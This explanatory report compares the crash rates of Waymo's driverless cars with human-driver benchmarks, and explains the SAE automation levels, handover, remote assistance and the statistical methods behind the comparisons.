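# Self-driving car safety compared with human drivers, and when an automated system should hand control back

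## Who is driving, and what does it mean to hand control back?

In a self-driving car, hardware and software do all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Engineers call that equipment an automated driving system, or ADS. Since 2020 companies have used these systems to sell taxi rides with nobody in the driver's seat, first in Phoenix, Arizona, and by late 2026 in fifteen American metropolitan areas as well as in China and the Gulf. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. Its cars have driven enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

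The evidence so far suggests that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, reported 68% fewer crashes per mile in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The same data offer almost no evidence about whether a machine can be trusted to decide when a person should take over, because a Waymo taxi never hands control to its passenger.

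### Who must notice, and who must act

The usual terms for driving automation come from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. *J3016* uses five technical criteria to sort automation into six levels. For most purposes, it is enough to ask who has to notice a problem and who has to deal with it.

| Level | What the system does | Who must notice a problem | Who must deal with it |
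|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment, at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver, who watches the road throughout | Driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in stated conditions | System, though the person must respond to an alert or an obvious breakdown | System at first, then the person on standby |
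| 4 | Does all the driving, in stated conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | System | System |

Nearly all the automation in privately bought cars is Level 2 or below. General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are all Level 2. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, according to the International Energy Agency, as reported in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Level 3 cars are very rare, IIHS notes, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

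People most often confuse Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to monitor the road, while a person in a Level 3 car only has to be receptive, which SAE International compares to hearing a telephone ring without having been listening for it. The person may look away, but must respond to an alert, and also to an obvious mechanical failure such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds. SAE does not expect them to notice a less obvious fault, such as the glass falling out of a side mirror.

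A level describes the roles that designers have given to the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does. A driver who neglects the road while a Level 1 feature controls the speed is still the driver. A higher level also does not mean a safer car, and the current edition of the scheme, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), includes an explicit note that it is not a safety standard. This edition has new one-line descriptions of the levels, and Level 4 is now described as automated driving with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The rewording addresses a real complaint about how the scheme is understood. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the clarity of the SAE scheme and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand by it, although they also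 concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

Levels 3 and 4 apply only inside an operating domain: the places, roads, speeds and weather the system was designed for. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on specified roads. A robotaxi's service area is the most visible part of its domain. Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) describes how operators map this area in detail and keep their cars inside it, and how some at first exclude motorways or awkward left turns. The domain can also limit operating hours. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that when Tesla extended its Austin service from 10 to 11 p.m., Elon Musk attributed the remaining limit to the difficulty of seeing pets in the dark.

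The limits of a system's operating domain can depend on road conditions as well as location. SAE describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane markings. Where the markings are faded for a short stretch, the system can use its digital map or follow the car ahead. If they are missing for longer, it has to prompt the human to take over. Someone must decide in advance how long is too long, and much of the difficulty of handing over lies in setting that threshold well.

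### One blocked lane, three cars

Suppose a van has double-parked on a two-way street, and the only way past it is to cross the double yellow line into the oncoming lane. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the SAE levels, gave a similar example in an interview with SAE International (2021).

Under SAE's definitions, the human is driving a Level 2 car even when the system is on, so the human has to see the van, judge the gap in the oncoming traffic and steer round it. The system may brake for the van or give a warning, but the driver cannot count on either.

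SAE's Level 3 examples are mostly motorway features, so the nearest equivalent is a crash scene that closes the lane ahead. The system has to detect the obstruction and respond to it. It then issues a takeover request, a signal that the person in the driver's seat should resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person looks up and takes the wheel. Wendling said bluntly that a car cannot sensibly hand over control in the middle of an emergency. It has to deal with anything urgent itself and hand over only afterwards, a principle she said Germany had already written into law. On this account, the car would do any braking needed at the crash scene before the person took over and worked out how to get past.

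A Level 4 robotaxi has no such person. If its software cannot work out how to pass the van, the car stops and signals the company's operations centre. A worker there looks through the car's cameras and sends an instruction, and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. If the worker instead steers the car past the van with a joystick, the passenger might not notice any difference, but Wendling explained that the vehicle then counts as Level 3 because it has relied on a human to drive.

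### Three ways of handing back

"Handing back control" can mean passing it to a person in the driver's seat, asking a remote person for help, or stopping the car with no human involved. All three are responses to the automated system's limits, but they can fail in quite different ways.

Handing back control depends on a person who may have been reading a moment earlier. The time budget, the interval between the takeover request and when the person must be in control, is therefore crucial. If nobody responds, some vehicles make a controlled stop in their path as a last resort, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. A Level 3 system may also pull onto the shoulder by itself when there is one. It remains Level 3 because it is not guaranteed to do so everywhere, for instance on a bridge without a shoulder.

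A person can help a self-driving car remotely in two ways. In remote driving, the person controls steering and speed directly. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or confirmation while the car keeps driving itself. In SAE's example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees on camera that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Sometimes the assistant draws a path for the car to follow, as Fox News' *The robotaxi price war has started. Here's everything you need to know* (2026) describes. Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines.

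Under SAE's definition, remote assistance is meant to let a trip continue. Remote assistants do not serve as backup monitors of the road, and one who joins after the car has stopped cannot prevent an earlier collision. Their bad advice can still cause harm, which is one reason training matters. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, published guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess these workers, which it presents as a voluntary baseline (AVSC, 2026).

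When nobody takes over from the car, it has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. The definition covers both a car parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on and one stopped in its lane. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that this is too loose. A human driver might stop in live traffic after a heart attack because humans cannot be redesigned, but engineers can design an ADS to cope with faults. On this view, an ADS that cannot get a working vehicle to a sensible place has itself failed. The objection is strong, because a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard for everyone behind it.

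Waymo's safety record comes from cars that ask a remote person for advice or stop by themselves. A low crash rate in such a fleet is evidence that the software, the stops and the remote advice work well together. It is not evidence that a person who has been watching a film can take the wheel in time, because nobody in the fleet had to do so. In some newer vehicles, passengers cannot take over at all. Business Standard's *Zoox vs Tesla* reports that Amazon-owned Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and that Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has none either.

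Waymo also runs cars with a human supervisor at the wheel. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, 64 involved cars operating without a driver and 25 involved supervised cars. Waymo uses the term "rider-only miles" for miles driven with no human in the driver's seat, whether or not a passenger is aboard.

### From Google's project to commercial fleets

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. *Tesla, Waymo und Baidu*, published by cash.ch, reports that when Google presented the work in 2010, its engineers described a future in which people would do other things while the car drove. The article dates the first small robotaxi deployments to 2018. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

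IIHS puts the next expansions, to San Francisco and Los Angeles, in 2022 and 2023, while Business Day's *Robotaxi race gathers pace as cities open up to driverless transport* (2025) puts them in June and November 2024. The earlier dates most likely mark limited service and the later ones full public access.

The technology company Baidu won China's first permits for commercial, fully driverless taxis in August 2022, for its Apollo Go service in Wuhan and Chongqing. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Zoox began giving free rides around the Las Vegas Strip that September, and in November Uber and the Chinese company WeRide launched a driverless service in Abu Dhabi.

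*Robotaxis in den USA* (2026), a German overview from December, credits Waymo with about 4,000 cars and roughly 500,000 paid rides a week across fifteen metropolitan areas. The ride figure may be out of date, since Waymo announced the same number in March, when it served ten cities. For California, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses firmer data from the state regulator and reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. He also found that nearly half of Waymo's miles there now carry no passenger, though these still count as rider-only miles. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

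Tesla now offers rides without a driver in eight cities in Texas and Florida, though its San Francisco cars still carry a safety driver. Zoox charges for rides only in Las Vegas, and estimates of its fleet range from about 50 to about 100 vehicles. In China the main operators are Apollo Go, which had passed 20 million total rides by February 2026, and Pony.ai and WeRide, each with more than 1,000 vehicles. Commercial driverless taxis also run in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, while Europe is still mostly at the trial stage.

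Nobody seems to have an exact count of the world's robotaxis. Dnews reports an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 in 20 cities. That is probably out of date, because the research firm BloombergNEF gave the same number for 2025 and expected 18,000 in 2026.

### The human starting point

Human driving in the United States has been getting safer while these fleets have grown. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death for about every 91 million miles. The rate for 2024 was 1.19, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) ranks the 2025 figure as the second lowest since its records began in 1975. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety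 Administration, is the federal road-safety regulator.)

NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The fair comparison is the first half of 2025, when the rate was 1.05, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026). The rate for all of 2025 was 1.10, and that full-year figure remains the better baseline for now. The National Safety Council, a non-profit that makes its own estimates, put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12, about a tenth higher than the government's, in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026).

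None of these figures is yet a human benchmark, meaning a crash rate that researchers have adjusted to resemble the driving robotaxis do. The national rate combines city streets with rural highways, and sober drivers with drunk ones. Of the 39,254 deaths in 2024, 11,904 involved a driver impaired by alcohol. Death rates also vary widely by place. In the first half of 2026, Illinois recorded 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.02 nationally.

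## How can a driverless car's crash rate be compared fairly with a human's?

The comparison uses crashes per mile, which requires crash and mileage counts for both the driverless fleet and human drivers. If the fleet has 2 crashes per million miles and humans have 4, the fleet's rate is 50% lower.

The four counts come from sources that weren't designed to be used together. Waymo publishes its own rider-only mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Its competitors publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) could therefore calculate a rate only for Waymo in *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figure of 68%. Robotaxi crash counts come from reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order (SGO), a federal order issued in 2021 and since amended. Human crash counts come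 from state databases of police reports, and human mileage comes from government traffic estimates.

### Which crashes count

Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate by Blincoe and colleagues (2023) that over half of all American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of injury crashes. But until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact. Federal records include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot and others hit by a descending parking gate arm. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing these totals with police statistics makes robotaxis look far worse than they are.

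An amendment to the SGO in June 2025 narrowed the gap. Companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. They must still report crashes with less damage if no other vehicle was involved, or if the robotaxi struck another vehicle or object. No human crash record follows this rule, so Waymo (2025) announced that it would stop comparing minor property damage with a human benchmark. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a Waymo team, had already called the results of that comparison inconclusive because they could not estimate a matching human rate. Even under the new thresholds, IIHS expects companies to report more fully than ordinary drivers do, because breaking the rule would put their business at risk. Robotaxis also have expensive, exposed sensors, so a slight knock can cause more than $1,000 of damage.

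One remedy is to add the missing human crashes back in, as Waymo does for crashes with any injury. If 32 of every 100 such crashes go unreported, police records contain only 68, so dividing the police count by 0.68 gives the full number. The "32% correction" therefore raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo's latest data show 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and the gap would still be about 74% without the correction.

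The correction for unreported crashes is also imprecise. It combines police data, insurance data and a national telephone survey, so its margin of error is hard to calculate. Waymo acknowledges that reporting habits may differ between cities. Its website gives two different national figures for the share of property-damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%.

Waymo does not adjust the police count of human airbag crashes for unreported cases, because nobody has estimated how many there are. It does not adjust the count for serious injuries either. This probably works against the company, because including any missing crashes would raise the human rate. A smaller share of these crashes should be missing than of minor ones, since drivers are less likely to keep quiet about a crash that sets off an airbag or badly hurts someone. The disadvantage of comparing only serious crashes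 is a much smaller sample.

| Outcome | What counts for Waymo | What counts for human drivers | Correction for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Its federal report mentions an injury to anyone | Police record an injury to anyone | Yes, assuming 32% are missing |
| Airbag deployment | Its report or video shows an airbag deploying in any vehicle | Police record an airbag deploying in any vehicle | None |
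| Serious injury or worse | The police report lists an incapacitating or fatal injury | Police record an incapacitating or fatal injury | None |

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police databases would not count such a vehicle either. The rule is consistent, but it means that if two drivers collide while swerving round a stopped robotaxi and neither touches it, their crash does not appear in Waymo's rate.

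Teoh and colleagues removed trivial robotaxi crashes instead of adding human ones. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and deleted duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736. For each one, the three authors asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%.

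The authors acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, but they checked them against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Those signs appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The authors could not judge human crashes the same way, because those enter the police data only when someone reports them. Still, a national survey and three readers' judgements of what is worth reporting are likely to err in different ways, and both methods find a large advantage for Waymo.

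### Counting vehicles instead of crashes

Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles. Suppose a robotaxi also travels 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet. The fleet's records show one crashed vehicle in 100 miles.

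The robotaxi has done as well as each of the human drivers, but it seems to crash twice as often if a researcher compares its rate of 1 with the human figure of 0.5. The rates differ because government mileage covers every vehicle on the road, while a company's mileage covers only its own.

National totals show how large the error can be. American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. It is an easy mistake because government summaries often list only the number of crashes. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier benchmarks, found that six of the ten based on police reports and public mileage did not use crashed-vehicle rates. The reviewers all worked for Waymo, which has an interest in pointing this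 out, but the arithmetic is correct.

Counting injured people causes a different problem, because a fleet's rate of injured people per mile would fall as the fleet grew, even if each car crashed just as often. When two robotaxis from the same fleet hit each other, the crash injures as many people as any other, but the fleet has contributed two cars' worth of mileage. Such collisions become more common as the fleet grows. This rate can't be calculated from the SGO, which records only the worst injury in each crash. The national figure of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles also counts people rather than crashes, which is another reason not to compare it with a robotaxi fleet's crash rate.

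Miles between crashes, a popular measure in company publicity, can mislead too, because the same difference in miles can mean different reductions in crash rate. A fleet that averages 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for humans, has a 25% lower crash rate. A fleet that averages 500,000, compared with 250,000 for humans, has a 50% lower rate, although the difference is again 250,000 miles. This example comes from the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of recommendations for such studies that academics, developers and insurance researchers wrote together. Waymo and IIHS staff both helped to write it, so their studies share some assumptions about what a fair comparison is.

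### Matching the streets

Where people drive affects how often they crash. The national death rate in 2023 was 2.7 times higher on surface streets than on freeways, according to Scanlon and colleagues. A benchmark that includes freeway miles would therefore understate the human crash rate for a fleet that mostly drives in town. Crash rates also differ between cities. In the journal version of their paper, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2026) put the rate of injury crashes on freeways at 2.3 per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in San Diego.

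Waymo makes its human benchmark comparable in two steps. First, it restricts the human data to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then adjusts for where in those counties its fleet drives, using a method that Chen and colleagues at Waymo developed in 2024. This method divides the map into cells of about half a square mile, calculates a human crash rate for each, and weights each rate by the cell's share of Waymo's miles.

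In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and they drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If the fleet crashed at the same rate as human drivers in each area, comparing it with their overall rate of 2.8 would make it look 71% worse than them.

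The real weighting adjustment is smaller but still substantial. When Waymo introduced it, using data to July 2024, it raised the human benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injury crashes. Both the weighting and the correction for unreported crashes favor Waymo. Without them, Waymo would still have about 66% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, instead of 82%, assuming the 29% increase continues to apply.

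Crash rates are higher late at night, but comparisons still cannot adjust for this because the mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. Without mileage by time of day, nobody can tell whether Waymo does worse at night or just drives more then. The human benchmark can also be out of date. The files Waymo released in September 2025 compared its driving up to that June with human crashes from 2022. American roads have since become safer, at least as measured by deaths, so the older benchmark makes Waymo look slightly safer by comparison. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by using human crashes from the same years in which Waymo drove.

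A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside. Of those empty cars, 81% were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. Some of the reduction in injury crashes must therefore come from having fewer people aboard. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone, such as pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag point is stronger, because airbag crashes are also 82% below the benchmark, which would be unlikely if empty seats explained most of the reduction in injury crashes.

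### What three crashes can show

Waymo's figures to June 2026 show 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark predicts, a difference of 55 crashes. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives about 58 expected crashes for human drivers over the same distance, which leaves 3 for Waymo. The percentages for each city are consistent with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

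With a count as low as 3, luck plays a large part. Another fleet with exactly the same underlying risk might have had one such crash, or six. Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet should have λ crashes on average, the probability that it has exactly *k* is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of average crash counts, λ, that fit reasonably well with the 3 crashes observed. The lower end is 0.6, the value of λ at which 3 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 8.8, the value at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by the expected 58 crashes gives 1% and 15%, so the data fit a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

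This calculation treats the 58 as exact, which is reasonable as far as random error is concerned, because the human rate is based on billions of miles. Waymo showed this with earlier data, in which its cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. When it varied the human mileage behind the benchmark, the confidence interval hardly changed once that mileage passed 100 million, because nearly all the uncertainty came from Waymo's smaller fleet.

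A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for an outdated benchmark, injuries that police misclassify, or missing police reports. Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the police report by the time it publishes, so its count of 3 serious crashes could rise. Three more would double it and lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 90%. That would still be a large reduction, but since so few crashes could change the estimate this much, the difference between 90% and 95% deserves little weight. Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare them.

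### Which human?

All these benchmarks describe the average mile driven by humans, including miles driven by people who were drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo defends this choice by saying it measures the effect of its cars on the "status quo", which is also how researchers evaluated earlier technologies such as electronic stability control. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets, provided the robotaxis replace typical driving.

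A comparison with the average human driver is less useful for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive, and consider both questions legitimate. They also warn that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

Goodall, whose work Scanlon and colleagues cite, estimated that a "model" driver, defined as sober, rested, attentive and cautious, crashes at two thirds of the average rate. If the same ratio held for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, the company's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 73%. But the ratio is a national figure for crashes in general, and drunk drivers are especially common in the worst crashes, so it may understate how well sober drivers avoid those.

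Newer cars make a tougher benchmark too, because they have better safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and still had 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Data on professional drivers, perhaps the most natural comparison for a taxi service, are poor. Several studies have used California ride-hailing companies' crash reports, which follow no standard rules and do not record how serious each crash was. Another study used instrumented cars to follow 5.6 million miles of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco. It caught many minor crashes but lacked enough detail on damage and injuries to match them with robotaxi data. Waymo says no public source gives both mileage and crashes of varying severity for these drivers.

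Comparing a driverless car with an attentive human is harder, because a driver's attention varies within a single trip. Nobody records how many miles people drive while fully alert, so a crash rate per mile can't be calculated for attentive drivers. Waymo instead simulates such a driver in particular situations. Waymo (2022) introduced this model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), in two papers as a reference point for its own software.

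NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. Its response times were statistically fitted to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The faster a danger becomes apparent, the sooner the simulated driver responds. Waymo can make the test harder by shifting the whole distribution of response times towards quicker drivers, and it sets a quicker standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. These response times apply only once a conflict has begun. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which also uses NIEON, distinguishes a road user's ability to stay out of conflicts from their response to one, and examines only the response.

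### The crash in Santa Monica

That limitation became a subject of public argument on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, described the crash in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, empty, into a side street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

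Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), put the speed at impact at under 6 mph. Waymo said its model showed that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, and called the difference a demonstration of its safety benefit. If the estimate is right, the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driving, because the energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed.

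Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, rejected the comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argued that the model starts too late. It covers only how quickly a driver brakes once a child is visible, and leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down because children were likely to appear. He wrote that a child stepping out between vehicles is ordinary at a school drop-off. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video so that others could see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

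Simple braking physics supports Koopman. A car braking hard enough to slow from 17 to 6 mph could stop completely in the same distance from just under 16 mph. The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but the NTSB notes that a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. If the Waymo had still been going 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance ahead, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. This is a rough estimate, and a slower car would also have met her at a slightly different moment. But it suggests that driving 2 mph slower, combined with the car's quick reaction, could have prevented the impact.

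A typical human might still not have been more careful. The Waymo was already 8 mph below the limit, and many parents in a hurry might have driven faster. But the benchmark Waymo chose is a careful and competent driver. NHTSA framed its investigation the same way. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened it to examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

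In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a model that could, in principle, address the criticism. Waymo built the model, called ReD (short for Reference Driver), with researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. ReD simulates how a competent driver revises their expectations as a scene unfolds and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. Academics can use the research code, but testing it on the Santa Monica crash would also require a detailed record of the scene. The announcement includes no new estimate for that crash, so the published figure of 14 mph is still based on a human driver who was also going 17 mph when the girl came into view.

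## What do Waymo's crash records show?

Waymo's latest figures, as of late November 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. Compared with the human benchmark for the same distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer), 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed (357 fewer), and 82% fewer with any injury (841 fewer). These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

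The percentages have barely changed since the previous release, which Waymo (2026) published in June. It covered 220 million miles to the end of March and showed reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%. But each release includes all the earlier miles, so a recent change would have little effect on the percentages. If the injury rate had doubled between April and June, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

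| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% | 90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% | 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% | 100% |
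| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% | 100% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A city's percentage reduction therefore depends more on its human drivers, and on how its police record injuries, than on the robotaxis. The San Francisco benchmark has 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, compared with 1.5 in Phoenix. Part of that difference is probably real, since drivers in a dense city hit more pedestrians and cyclists, and those crashes seldom set off an airbag. Another part may come from how readily the police record minor injuries. Counting airbag crashes depends less on an officer's judgement, and the reductions in those crashes fall in a narrower range, from 77% to 92%.

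The three figures of 100% are not equally strong evidence. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had 11 serious crashes over the same distance, according to the Los Angeles Times, so Waymo's zero is unlikely to be luck. In Atlanta, the benchmark is only about two, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers there would still have had about a 15% chance of having none.

### Intersections and rear-end crashes

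The total hides large differences between types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
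| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 missing crashes. If one driver makes the decisive mistake in a typical two-car crash, a car that never made such mistakes, but did nothing about other people's, would have about half as many crashes. The 96% fall in intersection crashes suggests that Waymo's cars also avoid most of those that other drivers would have caused.

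A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. If Waymo's cars never ran into anyone, and other drivers ran into them as often as into everyone else, front-to-rear crashes would fall by 50%, close to the 48% drop that Waymo reports. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

The airbag data fit this explanation. In the benchmark, about two thirds of airbag crashes involve an airbag deploying in the counted vehicle itself. For Waymo, the share is under a fifth. That would be expected if other cars mostly hit Waymo's vehicles from behind, because front airbags protect people when the front of their own car is hit. The general improvement is less clear for head-on crashes. Waymo had 9 that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, and that difference could be due to chance.

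A team led by Kris Kusano, who oversees safety data research at Waymo, had already found the intersection pattern with a fifth of the present mileage. Its peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven groups. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had the largest reduction in intersection crashes between vehicles, and its rate of single-vehicle injury crashes was also significantly lower. The team's earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, had found an injury rate 80% below that of human drivers. Waymo's website uses the papers' methods and lists each crash's federal report number, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Peer reviewers checked the method, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports.

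*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the same pattern without mileage. It looks at the kinds of crashes a fleet has, not how often it crashes, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents and used a language model to sort their written descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The human data ended in 2024, which left 828 incidents for comparison. Of these, 576 had no driver aboard under the broader of two definitions.

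For rear-end crashes, Jang divided the number of times the automated car struck another vehicle by the number of times another vehicle struck it. The ratio for human drivers as a group has to be 1, because each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Without Waymo, the dominant company in the data, the ratio was 0.14, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

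The ratio could also be low because automated cars brake abruptly. Drivers behind would then hit them more often, which would lower the ratio even if the automated cars hit others no less often. Jang looked for signs of this in how often the struck car was stationary and found none, but that is weak evidence, because a car braking hard may still be moving when another hits it. Crash rates are better evidence. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimated that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones. The interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the true difference may be close to zero. Abrupt braking may cause some of these crashes, but it has not pushed the rate visibly above that of human-driven cars.

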